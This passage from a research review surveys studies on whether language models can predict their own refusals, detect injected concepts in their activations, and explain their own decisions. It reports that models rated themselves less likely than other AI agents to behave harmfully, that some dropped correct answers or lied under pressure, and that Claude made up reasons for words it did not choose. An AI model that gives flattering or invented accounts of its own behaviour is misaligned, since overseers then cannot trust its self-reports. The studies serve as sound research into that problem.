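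Models also tend to refuse the same things. *TenetBench* (2026) gave models tasks that conflicted with Russian professional codes of ethics. Eleven of the models issued 274 refusals in total, and 251 of those (92%) were on tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 also refused. Based on Sonnet 5's overall refusal rate, one would expect 66%. The models seem to rank requests similarly by how objectionable they are, and to differ mainly in how objectionable a request must be before they refuse it.

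If so, a model could forecast well from the shared ranking and a rough idea of its own cutoff. Only the cutoff is specific to the model, and Llama's estimate of it was wrong. A model that has learned which requests chatbots refuse, but overestimates how strict it is itself, should show high sensitivity with a strong bias.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed, from 80.0% to 79.7%. The Claude models lost at least 15 percentage points. According to Gondil, this is because Claude and GPT often decline one part of a request and offer something else, whereas Llama usually either refuses or complies fully.

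GPT-5.2's error counts suggest how large this effect was. It predicted about 350 refusals, and a stricter score as low as 56.8% is possible only if it fully refused in fewer than 20 of those cases. So when GPT-5.2 said it would refuse, the user nearly always got some help. The same figures imply that most of its full refusals came after it had predicted it would help. That is odd enough to make the classifier worth checking. Gondil spot-checked 100 replies and found complete agreement on clearly safe requests, but acknowledges that borderline ones need formal human evaluation.

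### Letting another model make the forecast

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of that behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. If both models could use only what the examples taught them, GPT-4o, the stronger model, should predict Llama's behaviour at least as well as Llama does. If Llama did better, it might be using privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence can't get.

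The researchers asked models to predict properties of their own short answers. For example, they asked for the second letter of the model's completion of "Near the summits of Mount", so a model that would write "Fuji" should say "u". They also asked whether a number the model gave would be even, or whether it would pick the option that made more money. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning, and the test used different datasets from the training.

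| Model being predicted | Its own forecasts | The other model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Because each model did better on itself, a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues then changed how the trained GPT-4o answered by training it on another model's answers, without any questions about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself.

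The advantage had limits. Before training on their own behaviour, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, they couldn't beat that baseline when predicting properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer if a user pushed back or gave a hint (76.5% versus 74.5%).

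Refusals partly resemble both the successes and the failures. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate its answer internally and then read off the property it was asked to predict. That could work for a refusal, which often shows in the first word. (Whether such self-simulation counts as introspection is disputed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that it doesn't demonstrate introspection.) But refusing harmful requests is also a familiar chatbot habit, like giving in to pushback, and an outsider may be able to predict it just as well as the model can.

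Most of what models predict about such habits does seem to be general rather than specific to themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had twelve models predict how often they would do things like drop a correct answer under pushback or lie under pressure, then compared the forecasts with measured rates across nine evaluations. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the average correlation between forecasts and measured rates was only 0.24. It was 0.28 when the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, and 0.35 when a model's behaviour was predicted from other models' forecasts about themselves. Predicting it from the average of the other models' measured behaviour gave a correlation of 0.53.

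The forecasts also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as the forecaster's own (0.25 against 0.27). Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. Given only a description of the situation, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This bias could explain why Llama overpredicted its refusals, though Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 slightly underpredicted theirs.

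### When a self-advantage is just similarity

Llama may also predict Llama's behavior better than GPT-4o does because GPT-4o is a very different model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that any model is more similar to itself than to others. They therefore ask whether a model predicts itself better than it predicts a nearly identical model.

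One study tested 21 open-weight models on judgements about language. It compared the probabilities that a model assigned to two sentences, then asked the model which sentence was better English. The difference between the two probabilities gives the model's implicit preference, and its reply gives its stated one. Some of the models differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training.

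If a model had special access to its own preferences, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting the next word, once they accounted for how similar the models were. The replies were only weakly related to the probabilities, with correlations on grammar never above 0.25, though the models usually picked the correct sentence by either measure. These models weren't trained to predict their own behavior, so the result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, but it does show that their comparison needs a model more similar than GPT-4o to the one being tested.

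Some newer results suggest that models have an advantage in predicting themselves, even without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, among other things, a particular word of their next reply and which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations help others predict it slightly better than explanations written by another model, even a stronger one. Neither comparison controls for similarity as Song and colleagues do.

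General knowledge can also hide a real advantage in self-prediction. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so a signal that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's well.

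When the researchers looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a probe on the model's own activations predicted its success better than a probe on the other model's activations for factual questions, but not for maths. They suggest that what a model can recall is specific to it, whereas hard maths problems are hard for all models. The advantage was small, at most 0.034 when averaged over layers in an extended comparison that included a larger model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Selecting these questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because the other model is right exactly when this one is wrong, so any signal about the other model's success is misleading. And even if a probe can read a signal in a model's activations, the model may not be able to report it.

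The same approach would suit refusals. An experimenter could collect 100 requests that Claude refuses and GPT answers, and 100 that GPT refuses and Claude answers, then have each model predict both models' responses. A model that relied only on what chatbots in general refuse would make the same prediction for both, so it would be right about exactly one of them each time and score 50%. Using equal numbers would also prevent a model from doing well just by knowing it was the stricter of the two. If each model scored 65% on itself and 50% on the other, that would be much better evidence of self-knowledge than 95.7% on requests that most models treat alike. The experimenter should also collect predictions from a near-twin of each model.

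### Predicting a refusal without knowing its cause

A model could correctly predict that it will refuse the office cabinet request without knowing why. It may have learned that chatbots avoid questions about locks and predict a refusal from that, even if it refuses because the user gave no proof of ownership. Gondil's models rated how harmful each request was but didn't have to say what would make them refuse, so the study can't show whether they knew.

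Predicting whether an edit to a request would change the response tests a model's knowledge of the cause more directly than predicting the response alone. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. One version of each model learned from the results of such edits on itself, and a separate version learned from the results on the other model. Each model predicted the other's results as well as that model predicted its own, so the study found no sign of privileged access.

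In the cabinet case, the model could predict its response to the original request, to one with a copy of the lease, and to one about a jammed drawer with no lock. If it correctly predicts that it will refuse only the first, it has correctly predicted that the lease and the lock both matter. But it could have done this by simulating its response to each version in turn, which wouldn't reveal how the lease or the lock affected the outcome.

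## Tests of whether a model notices changes to its internal state

A model can correctly forecast its own refusals using only information about how chatbots behave. An experimenter can test whether its statements about itself depend on its internal state by altering its activations and checking whether the statements change too. In these experiments, "noticing" a change means only that the model reports a change more often when its activations have been altered than when they haven't.

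Conversation alone can't show whether a model notices changes to its internal state. In the office cabinet example, the model might write, "Something made me hesitate when I read the word 'lock'." Its training text contains many descriptions by people of their own thoughts, so it could write that sentence whether or not anything of the kind had happened. Its answers to follow-up questions would have the same problem.

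### The temperature example

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) compares two self-reports by Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini described how it had written a short poem about elephants and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. The paper attributes the whole description to mimicry of human writers.

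The second report was about sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If the model gives token $i$ a score of $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Raising a model's temperature spreads probability more evenly across tokens, so it picks the most likely ones less often. The prompt does not include the temperature. Gemini had to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding for "love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

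Comșa and Shanahan count the second report as introspection under a "lightweight" definition, which requires a report to accurately describe an internal state that helped cause the report. They offer the case as an illustration and didn't measure how often such reports are right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. The sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, but anyone else could have read it too. The researchers also tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could judge their own sampling temperature. The models nearly always answered "HIGH" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "LOW" after a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. Their judgments were no more accurate than guessing, or than the judgments other models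 made from the same text.

Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model could reread its own refusal, "I can't help with bypassing locks", and correctly infer that it had judged the request risky. That would satisfy the lightweight definition but not this stricter one, because the office worker could have inferred the same thing from the same words.

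### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to rule out this kind of inference in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by altering a state that the text doesn't reveal. The protocol has four steps:

1. Record the model's activation just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activation for the same prompt with other words. The result is a vector for bread.
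2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Add the vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.
4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports a thought and names the right concept, without naming it before reporting the thought.

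The order in the last step matters because steering makes a model talk about the concept. Once the model has written "bread" for no reason, it can infer from its own text that something is wrong. One reply from Claude Opus 4.1 doesn't count under this rule because the model denied detecting anything and mentioned its "typical amphitheaters" before correcting itself.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models tested. It succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 concepts at the best injection strength and layer (about two-thirds of the way through the network). It usually didn't report weaker injections, and stronger ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. After one injection of "ocean", it responded that it detected nothing and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

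Lindsey also tested several less interesting explanations:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | The model says yes regardless | No false alarms in 100 trials |
| The same vectors, with unrelated questions whose answer is no | Injection makes the model say yes to anything | No increase in yes answers |
| An invitation to discuss any concept if there is no injected thought | The model says yes so that it can talk about the concept | 18% detection in 50 trials |
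| Random vectors | Any disturbance has the same effect | 9 detections in 100 trials, and only at a greater strength |

A model with no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If half of the trials contain an injection, a correct report is strong evidence of one, with a probability of at least 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03), or 87%. Any other reply is weak evidence against an injection, because it lowers the probability only from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 1), or 44%.

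This evidence supports only Claude's claim to detect an injected concept and the name it gives that concept. Claude also called one injected thought "overly intense", a description it may have made up. It also needed a hint about what to look for, which a user who asks why a model refused doesn't give. When the prompt asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

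Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state did. The state must also influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the state as a state of its own before reporting it. He says the experiments give only indirect evidence for this last criterion.

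### Detecting that something happened, but not what

Replications in open-weight models suggest that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large models. The first two rows of the table below leave out garbled and off-topic replies.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
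|---|---|---|
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Correct concept at the best layer for naming it | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words rather than words related to the injected concept, which suggests that the models could not read the content of the injection. The correct guesses may have come from steering, which makes the injected word more likely whether or not the model has recognised anything. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt, it detected injections about as often but named the right concept less often at later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

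They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which people correctly detect that something has happened but invent an explanation of what it was. A model might similarly detect that something had affected its answer about the cabinet, then name theft because theft is the usual reason.

Their controls also suggest that some of the detections aren't real. At many layers, the models said yes just as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. At one of the better settings, in 29% of trials Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to either of these, so some of the effect remains. But control questions unrelated to injection, like Lindsey's, can miss a bias toward saying yes that appears only when the question resembles the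 injection prompt.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that the content of an injection can reach the answer. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier turn, and removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. With the best prompt and nine concepts to choose from, the team could use the model's late layers to recover "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread".

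Lederman and Mahowald respond that traces of steering can persist and influence an answer without the model recognising them. The effect of the prompt is also hard to predict. The same document cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that researchers had retrained its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell what they had done.

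### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection in a strong sense must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, which here means that the input alone can't account for the model's report. The second is second-order computation, which means that the report comes from a representation about the model's other representations, such as "my answer was a guess". The self-simulation that Binder and colleagues suggest could meet the first condition without the second.

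To show why accuracy isn't enough, they imagine a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation exceeds a threshold:

$$\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert > \tau$$

Adding a vector often makes an activation larger, so the rule could detect injections reliably. Its report would be accurate, and someone who saw only the text couldn't do as well. But the rule only compares a number with a threshold, and it doesn't represent the activation as the model's own state. Researchers could check what such a mechanism tracks by testing it on large activations without an injection, and on injections that don't change the activation's size.

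The definitions so far disagree about simple cases:

| Definition | The model infers its reason by rereading its refusal | The model reports an alteration because of the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Counts | Counts |
| Song and colleagues | Doesn't count | Counts, unless one excludes such low-level states |
| Lindsey | Doesn't count | Meets the first three criteria but not the fourth |
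| Singh and colleagues | Doesn't count | Meets the first condition but not the second |

Singh and colleagues first re-examined a test by Ji-An and colleagues, in which researchers label sentences according to the model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Simple classifiers that had only the input, before any layer had processed it, did at least as well as Llama 3.1 8B, so success on the test does not show that a model is reading its own activations. When the labels came from an arbitrary direction that did not match the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label.

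A model might correctly report that its harm signal was high for a request containing the word "steal". Anyone who read the request could guess the same thing, so the report would be poor evidence that the model had used the signal.

Concept injection meets the first condition by design, since the vector isn't in the input. But if every trial is either normal or injected, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its activations.

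Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both detected real injections above chance. When they could report only an injection or no intervention, they often called the misleading prompt an injection too. That mistake is understandable, because neither answer described what had happened. Adding a third option for a manipulated prompt made the test fairer, but the models still couldn't distinguish the two kinds of intervention. Llama was near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely passed the two-option test and failed the three-option test.

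Singh and colleagues conclude that the two-option results are compatible with a sensitivity to anything irregular. This explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, because a model with that sensitivity shouldn't report that nothing has happened. Qwen may simply have handled the three-option prompt badly. Either way, passing the two-option test doesn't show that a model tracks changes to its activations specifically.

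They couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter those models' activations. They accept that Lindsey defines his target functionally, by what the report has to do, and don't attribute the stronger claim to him. They object to the reading that a term like "introspective awareness" invites. Even a model that passed their three-option test would not have met the second condition.

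### A default "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, provides more direct evidence by tracing how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Features in the later layers, called gates in the paper, normally promote the answer "No". An injection activates many weaker features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates. This resembles the mechanism behind Claude's knowledge refusals, where a familiar name suppresses a default refusal.

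When the researchers returned the top gates to the levels they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they also had the model begin its reply by saying that it had detected a thought, so that it only had to name the concept, its success fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting an injected concept and naming it are largely separate abilities.

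The circuit is more complex than a single threshold, since different injections activate different features before the signals converge on the gates. It could still be a sophisticated anomaly detector. Macar and colleagues say it is unclear how to distinguish simulated from genuine introspection, and they warn that the mechanism may not extend to other self-reports.

Before post-training, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, with or without an injection. In checkpoints of another model, OLMo, the ability to tell whether a thought had been injected appeared with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. Removing the refusal direction from the post-trained Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues suggest that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal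 states. If so, a model that says it can't know why it refused may be repeating a trained denial, and its answer would be weak evidence that it lacks access to the reason.

### Asking whether the model meant to say something

In the experiment most relevant to reports about decisions, Lindsey tested whether a model would say it had intended a word it didn't write. Claude read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind. Lindsey then replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether Claude had meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

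Claude Opus 4.1 normally said that the word forced into its reply was an accident. It more often accepted the word as its own if the experimenter had injected the bread vector while it was reading the sentence. The experimenter also injected an unrelated word's vector to control for the effect of the disturbance itself. Injecting the bread vector only after the forced reply had no similar effect, so the timing mattered as well as the concept.

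The transcript was the same with and without the injection, so rereading it can't explain the difference. The answer must have drawn on the earlier activations, a kind of access that Eftekharizadeh couldn't establish for explanations from smaller models. Lindsey notes that a model could use anything between the raw text and a fully formed prediction of its reply, so the result doesn't show that Claude consulted a stored intention. The effect was strongest a little over halfway through the network, in a different layer from the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

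When Claude said it had meant the word "bread", it also made up a reason for thinking of it. Whether it accepted the word depended on its earlier state, but its explanation did not describe the real cause, which was the experimenter's vector.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a related split in open-weight models between how they react to a change internally and how they report it. After post-training, these models largely settle on the topic of an open-ended reply before its first token. If someone else starts the reply on a different topic, the model's next-token predictions become less certain. When asked, the models can also say that someone else wrote part of a reply, but they do this through a different mechanism, which becomes active only just before they have to answer the question.

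### Trying to change a hidden state

A model that has access to an internal state might also be able to control it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) adapted a method from neuroscience in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score. Four open-weight models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 rounds and tried to raise a score without knowing what it measured. A probe read the model's activations during the sentence and estimated, for example, the probability $p$ that the sentence was positive. The score was $100p$, rounded down, or 100 minus that number when the researchers rewarded a lower $p$.

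After correction for multiple tests, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a significant difference in the rewarded direction. All the effects were small, and 24 of the 45 came from the 40 comparisons about sentiment. The scores could explain some of the sentiment results, because a conversation full of high scores may make a model represent the same sentence more positively. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models didn't show reliable control. However, a model that can't control a state might still be able to report it, and larger models might have better control.

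### From an injected word to a refusal

An anomaly detector responds to departures from normal processing, but an ordinary refusal doesn't involve one. If training has taught a model to refuse whenever "open" and "lock" appear together, nothing unusual happens when it refuses the cabinet request. So a model could detect every injected concept and still give the wrong reason for that refusal.

If a model can identify a concept injected into its internal state, then that state can affect the model's report without first appearing in the text. This would contradict the strongest form of the claim that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. Faithful explanations of refusals would then be possible in principle, but each kind of explanation would need its own test.

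In one such test, an experimenter could inject the harmfulness direction while the model reads a harmless request about a jammed drawer, then ask for an explanation if the model refuses. If the model answers that someone could use the advice to steal, it has given the familiar reason, much as Qwen said "apple". If it says only that something feels unusual, it has noticed the injection without explaining the refusal. The most informative answer would be that the model had treated the request as harmful although nothing in the request suggested harm. The experimenter should also inject an unrelated direction strongly enough to cause just as many refusals, and check that this answer becomes less common.

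The intended-word test could be applied to refusals more directly. The experimenter would write "I can't help with that" as the model's reply to the drawer request, then ask whether the model had meant to refuse. If the model normally said no, but said yes when the concept of harmfulness had been injected earlier, its answer would depend on how it had processed the request. Such a model might also be able to say that it hadn't meant to refuse when a safety filter had produced the refusal. It could still give a false reason for the refusals it did make, as Claude did for "bread".

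## Training models to explain their own decisions

Most of the tests so far examine explanations from models that were not specifically trained to explain themselves. Researchers can also train a model on explanations they know to be correct. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* names this approach and argues that if training made a model's explanations match its internals and behaviour, a user could ask a follow-up question instead of running experiments on activations. The first difficulty is finding correct explanations to train on.

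### Preferences that the training data never stated

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around this by giving models preferences that the researchers had made up. They used 100 characters, each choosing between a different kind of thing. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute got a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and +100, and the character always chose the option with the higher score:

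$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for ceiling height and +20 for floor area, and two condos differ only on those. One with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores −38, and one with 0.3 and 0.2 scores −14, so Macbeth takes the smaller condo with the lower ceiling.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, without stating the weights. From new choices, they estimated the weights the models had learned, which correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, they asked the models to consider a choice for each character but report only the weights. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

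Guessing can't explain this. Common sense suggests that people like high ceilings, but the weights were random, so the one on ceiling height was as likely to be negative as positive. Without the training, the same models gave reports that correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, because they had made those choices in other conversations.

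In a second round of training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The result for the new characters is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because their weights weren't random and common sense could help a model guess them. For example, a model that picks the larger condo, as most people would, can report that preference correctly by describing what most people prefer. Comparing the reports with another model's guesses would show how much of the improvement came from common sense.

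### A stored fact or the real cause

Singh and colleagues point out that the first round of training could have taught the models a fact about each character, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", as well as a habit of choosing low ones. A model could then report the weights by recalling the fact, without monitoring how it chooses. If later training changed the habit but not the fact, such a model would keep giving the old, now inaccurate report. Plunkett and colleagues raise a similar possibility and take no position on whether their models introspect.

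Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open-weight Qwen3 models, whose internals they could examine. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. In a closer study of that size, accurate reports came much later than accurate choices, although the training never included a report:

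| Correlation | Checkpoint 1,000 | Checkpoint 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices with the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reports with the weights behind the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

When the researchers removed the effects of training one layer at a time, they found that the later checkpoint held the preferences five or six layers earlier in the network. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if it appears early enough for the layers that put things into words to use it. This fits another of their results, in which a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to give accurate reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

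They then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character, one starting from the early checkpoint and the other from the late one. For each model, the researchers scored how much every part of the new training mattered for choosing and for reporting. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the models with accurate reports, but on layer 49 in the others.

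This is good evidence that an accurate report and the choice it describes can share a cause. But all the accurate models came from the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the early checkpoint, so the measure may partly reflect how much training the starting model had received. The model could also use a single record of Macbeth's tastes for both tasks, without monitoring its choices. That would still be useful to someone who wants a true explanation, since changing the record would change both the choice and the report.

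### Explaining itself and explaining another model

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues ran experiments on a model's internals and inputs to determine the correct explanations. They trained models to answer three kinds of question: what an internal feature responds to, how patching an activation would change the output, and how removing a hint would change the answer to a multiple-choice question. For the last two, an explanation counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the output would change and what the output would be.

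| Question about Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

So Qwen explained itself better than Llama explained it. Li and colleagues also tested how well other models could describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model compared the descriptions with reference descriptions and scored them out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own features, and a close relative, the older Llama 3 8B, did just as well with 77.0, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between its activations and the smaller model's. The advantage therefore seems to come from having activations similar to those of the model being explained, as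 Song and colleagues' objection about near-identical models would predict.

Self-explanation needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own.

The advantage on hints also conflicts with Karvonen and colleagues, who trained the same two models to predict the effects of edits and found no benefit when a model predicted itself. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Qwen can predict what it would answer without a hint by working out its own answer internally, but Llama has to learn which mistakes Qwen makes.

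Another problem is that training an assistant to explain itself also changes the assistant. Li and colleagues collected the correct answers from the original model and kept that model fixed, so strictly speaking the explainer learns to explain the model as it was before this training.

### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested which of the two models the explanations describe after training. They ran Qwen3-8B on each prompt with and without a cue. The correct explanation stated whether removing the cue would change the response, and to what. They then trained the model to minimise

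$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{M}(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_{M}(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term falls as the model $M$ assigns a higher probability to the correct explanation $e$ when asked the question $q$. The second penalises changes in behaviour, measured by how far the probabilities of responses $y$ to ordinary prompts $x$ have moved from those of the original model, $M_0$. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the main experiment and 0 in a comparison without the penalty.

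The researchers trained a separate model for each of three tasks. The first task used hints in multiple-choice questions. The second used Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly, with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) as the cue. The third used requests the model might refuse, with a system prompt that gave the user a role. Before training, the model's explanations were right only 14% to 18% of the time, even with examples to follow.

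The penalty limited the change in behaviour but didn't prevent it, so for some prompts the correct explanation of the original model's behaviour was no longer correct for the current model. All the training explanations described the original model. Yet on new hint questions, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time and the original behaviour 78.5% of the time. Where the two behaviours differed, its explanations matched the current one in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for the Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, explanations matched the original model better.

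The new behaviour might simply have been easier to explain. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, about ten percentage points less often than the changed model explained itself. This is a strong comparison because the copy was nearly identical to the model it explained, unlike GPT-4o in the study by Binder and colleagues.

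They also patched activations in the hint task and measured how far each patch moved the model's answer and its explanation. Across layers and positions, the two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the untrained model. Both prompts contain the same question, which could account for some of the correlation, but this was also true for the comparison models. Results were more mixed for the answer the model would give *without* the hint. The answer and explanation moved together only when the activations came from a prompt where removing the hint mattered. The researchers didn't run this test on refusals.

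They propose that coupling requires the training explanations to stay close to the model's current behaviour, but this doesn't fully explain their results. When they deliberately mislabelled some explanations at every step, coupling appeared if at least 70% were right and collapsed at 60%. However, coupling also appeared when all the explanations came from Llama, whose explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, though accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Coupling also grew stronger at high learning rates, which moved the model further from its original behaviour.

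### A refusal that depends on the user's role

For the refusal task, GPT-5 wrote system prompts meant to push the model toward refusing or helping. One described the user as an assistant at a children's after-school homework programme. Suppose that prompt comes before the office worker's request about the filing cabinet:

| | With the role | Without the role | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
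| Original model | Refuses | Helps | Removing the role would change the response to help |
| Model after training | Helps | Helps | Removing the role would not change the response |

If the trained model's explanation is that the role makes no difference, the explanation is correct for that model but wrong for the model that supplied its training explanations. For refusals, the trained model's explanations were correct for itself rather than for the other model in 63% of the cases where the two models differed.

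That figure may understate the coupling. A judge model labelled free-form replies as refusing or helping, so some apparent differences between the original and current models would come from chance or the judge's mistakes. In those cases, explanations should match each model's label about half the time. If such cases made up 55% of the differences, and explanations matched the current model's behaviour in 79% of the rest, the overall figure would be 63%.

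A more serious limit is that the model never learned to explain that a change would turn its response into a refusal. Safety training had made the model's refusals so stable that changing the role rarely affected them, and cases where the response changed into a refusal were extremely rare. The office worker may need this kind of explanation. Suppose a system prompt includes a statement that the landlord has confirmed the user's right to the cabinet, and the model helps. If the model would refuse without that statement, the correct explanation is that removing it would change the response to a refusal.

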